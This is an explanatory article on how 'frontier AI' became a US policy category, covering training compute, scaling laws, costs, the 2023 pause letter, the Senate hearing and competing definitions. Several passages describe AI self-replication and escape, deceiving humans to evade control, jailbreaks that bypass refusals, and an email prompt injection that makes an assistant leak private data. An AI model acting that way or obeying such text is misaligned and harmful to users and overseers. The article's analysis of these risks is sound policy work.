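# Frontier AI models and their developers in US policy

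## How the largest AI models were built in early 2023, and why few companies could build them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies and other bodies that train them. US policymakers began to treat the two as a separate policy category in 2023. Until then, federal policy had mostly dealt with AI as a whole and sorted it by use, such as hiring, lending or policing. The word "frontier" now appears in state laws and bills before Congress, but its meaning varies. Some definitions are relative to the best existing models, some cover any model that could cause severe harm, and some are based on the amount of computing used in training.

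These definitions are easier to follow with some knowledge of how companies built such models in early 2023, and what the work cost them.

### Foundation models

The largest models of early 2023 were foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Engineers had built most older AI systems for a single task, such as filtering spam. A foundation model is intentionally incomplete, and the same one can be used in both a chatbot and a search engine. Any flaw in the model carries over to everything built on it.

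A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, whose values are usually called the model's weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this across hundreds of billions of tokens. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data, and developers could use a large share of the public web. Bommasani and colleagues also attribute the models' scale to better chips and the Transformer, a 2017 model design that lets those chips do much of the work in parallel.

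GPT-3 is a convenient example because its developer, OpenAI, disclosed its size and what data it was trained on, which it did not do for GPT-4 in 2023. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of text. About 60% came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the rest from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia.

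Training a model is very expensive, but it happens once. After that the parameters stay fixed unless someone trains the model further (fine-tuning), and each use is cheap. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs a few cents. There is therefore a barrier to building such a model but hardly any to using one.

A developer can let others use a finished model in two main ways. It can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, through a chat page or an interface that other companies' software can call, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Customers send and receive text but never get a copy of the model, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the model or cut a customer off. The developer can instead publish the weights, as BigScience, an international research collaboration, did in 2022 with BLOOM,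 a model of about GPT-3's size. Anyone with enough hardware can run and fine-tune an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to withdraw it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate from two numbers:

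C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, to reach a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 operations. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls this formula the common approximation.

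For GPT-3 the sum is:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 operations in their table because they start from a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to perform them. The executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a little over 300 times as many.

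The rule is rough, partly because it ignores attention, the step in which a Transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues put attention at under 10% of the total compute for the models they examined. N should also include only the parameters that are active for a given token. Google's T5 model uses half of its parameters on each token, so its multiplier is 3. These details matter little when two models differ a hundredfold in compute, but they could matter to a company close to a legal threshold.

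Training compute depends on how much text a model processes as well as how many parameters it has. One of the smaller GPT-3 variants has about 2.7 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model from Facebook. Yet the two took about the same amount of compute to train, because RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion tokens of text and the GPT-3 variant only 300 billion.

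### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a specific reason to expect that a run as large as GPT-3's would pay off. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained a wide variety of language models, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured the loss of each one. Loss is the model's average error at predicting the next token. It fell along smooth curves as they raised the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. The shape of the network (whether it was deep or wide, for instance) made little difference. For parameters, the curve is:

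L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by about 5%. When compute is used optimally, its exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

These are small gains for a lot of money, but they are dependable, and a lab can measure the curve on cheap models before it commits to an expensive one. Kaplan and McCandlish used the curves to help decide how large GPT-3 should be and how much text it needed. Brown and colleagues then extended the trend to roughly 100 times more compute and found only slight deviations from it.

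The advice on how to spend compute changed. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with a bigger budget should put most of it into more parameters and only a little into more data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the size of GPT-3 to that conclusion. Two years after Kaplan's paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study from the AI company DeepMind based on over 400 training runs, found that developers should increase both in equal proportion, so that a model with twice the parameters trains on twice the tokens. To test this, the researchers trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model across a large range of tests. By 2023, parameter count was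 therefore a poor guide to which model was the most capable. Compute was a better guide, though Chinchilla and Gopher show that two models trained with equal compute can differ considerably in capability.

In early 2023, a developer could forecast the loss of its next model fairly well but had much less idea what people would be able to do with it. Loss is an average over text, and scaling laws do not predict which skills a model will have. GPT-3, for example, could often perform a new task, with no further training, when a user put a few worked examples in the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody had specifically trained for this ability or anticipated it. The effect of the examples depended on the model's size. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, adding examples to the prompt cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the full GPT-3's by 10%.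 Other skills barely appeared even in the full model, which answered 71% of the questions in one trivia test correctly but could restore a word spelled backwards only 0.4% of the time. Researchers have since disputed how suddenly such abilities appear.

### Money, chips and staff

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, so Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated it from public information about hardware, prices and training times. Their main estimate includes electricity and only the value that the hardware lost during the training run, since chips are still worth something afterward. By that method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, the most of any model announced by the end of that year. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, was second at about $30 million. Estimates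 based on cloud rental prices for the same kind of hardware were about twice as high on average.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy outright, twenty times the amount they count toward the cost of the training run. The lower figure applies to a company that already owns a large cluster and will use it again. A newcomer would have needed something closer to the higher figure, or a partner willing to lend the machines.

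Developing a model also involves experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, which bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. Counting all of this compute, Cottier and colleagues estimated hardware costs of $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Staff pay, including company shares, was 29% to 49% of total development costs for the four models they studied in detail, while energy was only 2% to 6%. The figures for individual models are uncertain, and the true totals were probably higher because these figures leave out data center buildings and the purchase of training data.

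The cost of training the largest models had been growing by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are still growing, by 3.5 times a year, and that training compute for leading language models has grown by 5 times a year since 2020.

Even a rich company needed large numbers of the right chips, with fast connections between them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Google designs its own AI chips and rents some out, but has never sold them. A cluster also has to run for a long time with little room for error. After training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug in their software had left material from some of the tests used to evaluate the model in its training data. Training it again would have cost too much, so they kept the model and dropped several of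 the affected tests from their paper.

The necessary staff were also scarce. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one workshop participant compared this kind of work to experiments at large particle accelerators. Separate teams have to build and maintain the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms, run the experiments and test the model for problems. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and Cottier and colleagues counted 284 contributors to GPT-4.

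Cottier and colleagues conclude that only a handful of large companies and government institutions could afford to train the largest models. They argue that a few developers can coordinate on safety more easily than many, but see a danger that a powerful technology could develop with little public oversight. The small number also meant that government rules about training the largest models would apply to only a few organizations, rather than to the large part of the economy that rules about using AI would cover.

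### US AI policy before March 2023

Federal officials had taken the second approach. Their two main general documents on AI at the start of 2023 both covered uses and harms, and neither treated the largest models as a separate class.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. Its recommendations were non-binding (National Law Review, *White House Unveils Blueprint to Guide Use of AI, Automated Systems Technology*). It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The officials who announced it, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), gave examples of people it was meant to protect, including fathers whom police wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition, and Black patients who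 missed out on kidney transplants after an AI system rated their disease as less risky.

None of those cases depends on a large model. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* deliberately leaves technical sophistication out of its definition and covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. A simple formula that a bank uses to turn down loans would qualify. The Blueprint uses this test because technical definitions change with the speed of innovation and because harms occur "even with less technologically sophisticated tools".

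The other document came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, on January 26, 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organizations of all sizes and in all sectors. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and ties the level of acceptable risk to the context in which someone uses a system. It mentions large models only in passing. An appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software lists the difficulty of predicting how "large-scale pre-trained models" will fail, and another passage gives large language models as one possible subject for a more specific guide. NIST also writes that development and deployment should stop, in a safe manner, where "catastrophic risks are present", but that advice covers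 every kind of AI system and leaves the judgment to the organization.

Timing explains part of this. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST began work in 2021, well before generative AI made headlines, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted. When the final version came out, ChatGPT had been public for less than two months.

Policy organized around uses was also hard to apply to foundation models. NIST observed that the organization developing an AI system often will not know how others may use it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a particular system with particular users than about a model that people could adapt to any number of unforeseen purposes. A hospital that buys a tool for ranking patients can ask what happens when the ranking is wrong, but the company that trained the underlying model made its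 main decisions about data, testing and release before that use existed.

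## March to June 2023: officials and companies single out the most powerful models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, less than seven weeks after NIST published its framework. Customers could use the model through a paid version of ChatGPT or build it into their own software, while the weights stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. Outside experts checked whether it would produce disinformation, help with weapons, or cause other such problems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether it could carry out certain actions on its own.

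Over the next three months, the strongest models and the companies behind them became a policy subject separate from AI in general. People defined this group in several ways, mostly without using the word "frontier".

### The pause letter

Eight days after the release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human existence, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. According to The Decoder, they include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

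The signers wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. A company could have kept selling its existing chatbot, and a hospital could have kept developing a diagnostic tool. Their worries included propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilization, but they asked for a halt only to the training of the next, larger models. They noted that OpenAI itself had suggested that "the most advanced efforts" might at some point need to limit the growth of their training compute. They also wanted governments to track highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability".

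GPT-4 was a convenient marker because everyone in the field knew it, but the letter contains no test of how powerful a system is. Because GPT-4's size and training data were secret, another lab could not easily compare a planned training run with it. The marker was also fixed, which hardly mattered for a six-month pause. But a permanent rule for anything "more powerful than GPT-4" would have covered more models every year, eventually including cheap and ordinary ones.

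### The White House meeting of May 4

The White House singled out companies rather than models. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden joined briefly. The White House described the four as American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation" and gave no other criterion for choosing them.

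The White House did not invite Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Mollman (2023) reported in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* that an administration official told CNN the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. Zuckerberg had just called AI Meta's largest single investment, and the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that Meta had been investing in the field for over a decade. But Bosworth expected Meta to commercialize its generative AI only by December, and Reuters had reported on an internal memo in which Meta executives admitted that the company had been slow to adopt suitable hardware.

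The official's explanation suggests that the White House considered which companies were ahead at the time, and above all whose chatbots the public was using. Spending on AI was not enough to get a company invited. A company also did not need to have trained the model behind its product. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, ran its new Bing chatbot on GPT-4. The companies that meet such a test can change within weeks. In July, Meta was among the seven companies that made safety pledges at the White House.

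The White House invited only a small group of companies, but the agenda covered AI more broadly. Officials and executives discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against attackers, all of which suit the most capable models well. The officials also asked the companies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework, which cover AI of every kind. According to Mollman, the administration's concerns ranged from deepfakes and job losses to the physical dangers of self-driving cars. The White House did not yet have any rules meant specifically for the companies it had invited.

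### The Senate hearing of May 16

Twelve days later, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, together with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. The official transcript is the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of AI software imitating his voice to read remarks written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms of AI in general, including housing discrimination, voice-cloning fraud and job losses.

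A pause found little support at the hearing. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush version of the proceedings, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the open letter as a call for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that it concerned only systems like a future GPT-5. Altman thought the letter should have focused on whether a model had passed audits and safety tests, not on how many months had gone by. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal warned that other countries would not wait.

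Altman's own proposal was aimed at much the same models as the letter, but with a license in place of a halt. He suggested that the government require licensing and testing for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman gave three:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away
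- safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers
- audits by independent experts

His written testimony is slightly softer and speaks of "licensing or registration requirements".

#### Where to put the threshold

Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered, and he asked Altman for a definition. Altman answered that the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, was to require a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He said the threshold would have to change over time and might have to come down, for instance, as more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he considered harder to write but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to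 manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

The choice between a compute threshold and a capability threshold matters most for licenses to develop a model rather than release one. A company can calculate the compute of a training run before it begins, but it cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists. A capability threshold therefore works better for licensing releases than for licensing training. The executive order of October 2023 used compute, although Altman preferred a threshold based on capability.

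His examples also left it unclear whether any existing model would need a license. Marcus told the senators that current systems could already subtly shape people's beliefs, so a threshold based on persuasion might have covered chatbots already on the market. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

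#### The "true frontier models"

Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the "small set of people in the lead", and that the rules should leave room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He conceded that someone could still cause great harm with a smaller model.

Booker was uneasy about how few companies there were, and noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman replied that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train "the true frontier models", and that those companies deserved "incredible scrutiny". He saw some danger in this concentration but also an advantage, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. In an earlier answer, which Hendrix recorded, Altman said the United States might be able to set standards that other countries would have to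 work with, because developers needed chips that were in limited supply and the United States had power over the companies involved.

Altman used the word "frontier" in passing without defining it, and no senator asked him to. From the context, he meant the most capable models that anyone could build at a given time. That test is relative to other models, whereas the license he had proposed depended on what a model could do.

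#### Senators' support and IBM's answer

Several senators liked the idea of an agency. Lindsey Graham, the full committee's senior Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build, and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses. Welch, a Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that an agency was essential. Marcus agreed that one was needed but warned that heavy rules might keep small competitors out. Critics of licensing soon took up the same objection.

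These senators' ideas were usually broader than Altman's plan. Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a license and did not mention a threshold. Welch wanted his proposed agency to deal with privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation, on social media as well as in AI. There was broad interest at the hearing in regulating AI, but much less discussion of whether the law should treat the strongest models separately.

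Marcus instead suggested drawing the line by audience size, with a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before a company offered a system to something like 100 million people. That rule would cover a mediocre chatbot with a huge audience but not a much stronger model that stayed in the laboratory. His example of a frightening product was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let an existing kind of model use the internet and write code. Its risks came from what people had built around a model, so a rule that covered only the training of new models could have missed them.

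Montgomery opposed singling out powerful models in law. IBM favored what it called precision regulation, which would set rules for deploying AI in specific uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and would not regulate "the technology itself". A company using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess its effects and test it for bias. This resembled the approach of the Blueprint and of the EU's draft AI Act, which Montgomery praised. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said she did not think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. She argued that existing regulators could act at once on harms already happening, but when Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, she agreed.

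Hirono saw a weakness in Montgomery's position. She said it is difficult to sort general-purpose AI by use because the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. She also found it hard to imagine how licensing would work.

Altman had changed his 2023 position by May 2025, when he asked at a Senate hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Tech Policy Press reported. Asked about having NIST set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it," but added that it could be helpful. Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier call for a licensing agency with the new hearing's subject, how the United States could win a global race in AI.

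### A definition in two parts

On May 25, 2023, nine days after the hearing, Google DeepMind announced *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. The paper gave a fuller argument for looking at the model as well as its use. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, three of the companies at the White House meeting if DeepMind is counted as part of Google. The others came from universities and nonprofits.

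Shevlane and colleagues observed that many attempts to govern AI, including the draft EU law, concentrated on high-risk applications. They did not object to this, but argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could do harm even in a setting that looks safe. Their paper therefore deals with the properties of the model. It also contains a definition of the "frontier", which the authors call a loose one. A model belongs to the frontier if it meets both of these conditions:

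- Its capabilities are close to, or beyond, the average of the most capable existing models.
- It differs from other models in scale, in design, or in the mix of capabilities and behaviors that results.

The first condition exists because a more capable model can do more kinds of tasks, including harmful ones. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail to cause harm on a very large scale. A weak model would be of little help to them.

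The second condition, novelty, concerns how much people know about a model. Researchers may not discover some of a model's abilities until long after its training. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Many people have had time to discover an older model's abilities and faults, so more is known about it than about a new model with the same score on standard tests.

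A close copy of GPT-4, with the same design and abilities, would meet the first condition but arguably not the second, because most of what people had learned about GPT-4 would apply to it too. A small model with an unusual design would meet only the second condition. A model larger than GPT-4 and better at most tasks would meet both.

Because the definition is relative, a model can drop out of the frontier when competitors overtake it, even though it has lost none of its abilities and is just as useful to a criminal as before. The definition would also be difficult to enforce. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that calculating "average capabilities" would take many judgment calls about which tests to include and how much weight to give each one. A company could not know for certain, before training a model, whether it would count as a frontier model.

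Shevlane and colleagues distinguished frontier models from dangerous ones. They said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its developer did not intend. They defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, helping with weapons, and spreading copies of itself. They expected such capabilities to appear first in frontier models, so they said developers should look for them there.

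The checks proposed in the paper would begin before training. A developer would test earlier and smaller models for warning signs, keep testing during the training run, and delay or stop the run if the results were bad enough. Under a mature system of regulation, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run, which is close to Altman's license for development. Tests on smaller models would give no warning of capabilities that appear only at a larger scale, a limitation noted in the paper.

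Such testing had only just started. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own, and OpenAI had checked whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals. The case for focusing on the frontier rested mainly on what future models might do. As evidence that experts took the danger seriously, Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The survey measured opinion and did not show that any model of the time could have caused such a catastrophe.

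The paper also gives two reasons for placing special duties on "frontier AI developers": they had the models, money and expertise that testing requires, and they were the most likely to create an extremely dangerous system by accident. It calls on these companies to test their models, give outside researchers access and report the results. It also recommends that governments require outside audits of highly capable general-purpose systems.

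### Early uses of the term

In May 2023 "frontier" still had two senses. The ordinary one was the leading edge of a field. Shevlane and colleagues' paper refers to "the research frontier", and Shevlane's announcement of it, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), describes a responsible developer as one working "at the frontier of AI capabilities". The other sense was a class of models or companies, as in Altman's "true frontier models" and the paper's "frontier AI developers".

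The second sense was probably familiar to people at the leading labs by then. Altman used it in front of senators without explaining it. Shevlane and colleagues defined the frontier, but wrote about frontier models, frontier developers and a "frontier training run" without defining those terms. They also thank the participants of two events in February 2023, before the release of GPT-4, so several of them had been discussing the subject for some time. This doesn't show who first used the term.

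Other descriptions were more common outside these circles. The White House had written about companies at the "forefront", the pause letter had compared systems with GPT-4, and Altman himself referred to "the most powerful models" in his written testimony.

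## July 2023: a definition based on danger, and the case for regulating early

Shevlane and colleagues had defined the frontier by comparing models with one another. Six weeks later, on July 6, 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) based its definition on the harm a model could do. It used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". It also made a much fuller case for special rules than Altman had made to the Senate in May.

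Six of the paper's 24 authors worked at companies that the proposed rules would cover, with three at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind and one, Eric Horvitz, at Microsoft. Two academic authors also had ties to OpenAI, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Anderljung and colleagues note that they did not all agree with every claim and did not speak for their employers.

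### The definition, clause by clause

The definition sets no numerical threshold for "highly capable". Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify, because the models of 2023 could already do a great deal and nobody could reliably predict when a dangerous ability would appear. To make a rough first selection, they suggested a threshold of training compute, possibly one that no model had yet reached.

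The definition covers only foundation models, so it excludes narrow systems, even very dangerous ones. The paper's example is a drug-discovery program that researchers had set to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Anyone who builds such a tool on purpose intends the harm or can foresee it, so existing laws should already apply, and legislatures could amend them if they do not. A company that trains a general chatbot, however, may not know that its model has the same ability. A foundation model does count as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it into a dangerous narrow system.

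Because of the word "could", the definition includes models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Many of the paper's precautions, such as assessing risks before training, must begin before there is a finished model to test, so somebody must judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. A developer might take all these precautions with a model that turns out to be harmless.

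By severe risks, Anderljung and colleagues meant significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through either misuse or accident. They did not draw an exact line, but listed four abilities that could be dangerous enough:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- creating and spreading very persuasive disinformation, tailored to each recipient, with little instruction from a user
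- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power that could have catastrophic results
- evading human control by deceiving people

Under the definition, an ability counts only if it adds to the danger. When instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them makes little difference. Biased hiring software and most of the other harms in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights fall outside the definition. The authors wanted other rules to address those harms urgently.

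Under this definition, a model can leave the frontier if society's defenses improve enough that its abilities no longer pose a severe risk. It does not leave when a competitor overtakes it, as it could under Shevlane and colleagues' definition. Even the best model in the world might not qualify. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no general-purpose model in July 2023 appeared to have capabilities dangerous enough to qualify, so their proposal was mostly about models that did not exist yet.

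### Abilities that nobody expected

Like Shevlane and colleagues, Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular uses of AI were valuable but not enough. They gave three reasons, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

The unexpected capabilities problem rests on three premises. Specific abilities can improve suddenly as developers scale up their models, even though average error falls smoothly. A foundation model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If these premises are true, a developer can release a dangerous model in good faith. Rules for hospitals or power plants will not prevent the harm, because the person who discovers a dangerous ability may be an anonymous customer.

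In 2023 there was good evidence for the last premise besides the late discovery of step-by-step prompting. A model did much better when given a few simple tools, such as a calculator and a search engine. Faults could also stay hidden. Years after GPT-3's release, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told reporters that a company cannot discover some of a model's abilities until a million people have used it.

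A single test before release would therefore not be enough. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test models during training, as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed, and then to repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, while the models were in use.

### Misuse after release

The deployment safety problem is that a developer may know about a model's dangerous ability and still be unable to keep people from using it. Nobody knew how to specify exactly what a model should do and ensure that it always did it. Developers trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but users found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that got around the refusals. Attackers could also hide instructions in ordinary text. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient might get the recipient's AI assistant to forward private data.

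Better training cannot remove this problem completely, because the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who uses it. A model that writes internal announcements for a company can also write disinformation for a propagandist, and the developer cannot tell these uses apart while building the model. The first problem also makes this one worse, since a developer cannot design safeguards against an ability it does not know about.

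Safeguards have improved since then but still fail in some cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests in which the company used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring to catch some of what the model does not refuse.

### How fast capabilities spread

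The proliferation problem begins with the gap between the cost of training a model and the much lower cost of using it. Far more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. They might get access because the developer published the weights, because a competitor built something equivalent, or because someone stole the model. Criminals and hostile governments would then have a copy that no regulator could control. Anderljung and colleagues supported their argument with five cases:

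| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Fake social media accounts with its pictures | Available immediately; the accounts came to light later that year | Nvidia published the model |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | OpenFold, an open model of similar ability | About 2 years | Other researchers reproduced it |
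| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months | A competitor built its own model |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Copies of the weights on several websites | About 1 week | Users broke the terms of access |
| ChatGPT | Stanford's Alpaca, an attempt at a cheap imitation | About 3 months | Researchers trained LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers |

LLaMA is the best evidence in the table. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them publicly. The Gopher case shows that a rich competitor could catch up quickly, but a criminal group could not have done what DeepMind did. Alpaca cost less than $600, but its makers started from a model that Meta had already paid to train, and later research suggested that such imitations do not match the models they imitate. StyleGAN and AlphaFold 2 are narrow systems, so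 neither would count as frontier AI under the paper's definition. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the cases were not necessarily typical and that some of them might be beneficial.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading models, and that this gap had narrowed over two years. On that evidence, a regulator has less than a year after a dangerous ability first appears before anyone can download a model that has it, unless open-weight developers hold such models back.

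### Why the authors wanted to start early

Because of all three problems, Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during a model's development. A thief can take the weights before release, and once they have spread, no penalty can bring them back. A company may also use a model internally, or let contractors test it, long before releasing it to the public.

There was also a practical reason, which Altman had given too: a regulator would have only a few developers to supervise. They could afford to comply, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP, for instance, would have cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. Smaller companies that built products on such models would benefit if the developer had already dealt with the worst dangers. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that this reasoning depended on training staying expensive. If millions of people could one day train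 such a model, the paper said, regulating its use and preparing defenses against it might be better.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that governments start by setting up a process for writing safety standards, involving experts, companies and the public, and by getting information to regulators through reporting requirements, audits and whistleblower protections. A regulator could later gain the power to fine companies that broke the standards, or to require a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps also to develop one. The United States already regulated some risky research in this way. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

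Under the proposed standards, the rules for releasing a model would depend on which of four risk levels it was assigned. A model at the lowest level, such as a chatbot that can answer elementary school questions about biology, would need no extra restrictions. A model would fall into the second level if tests found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, and its developer would release it and watch it closely, for perhaps a year. A third-level model has both dangerous and safe uses, like an assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them. Its developer could release it with strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. A model at the highest level might be an assistant that can design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself. The developer should not release that model and should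 consider deleting it.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that early rules could become fixed while people still understood the technology poorly. But a regulatory system takes a long time to set up, and AI was advancing fast. If governments waited for proof that a model was dangerous, they would start building the system when they already needed it. They could write standards and require reports without such proof, and leave licenses until the evidence was stronger.

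### Options for a legal definition

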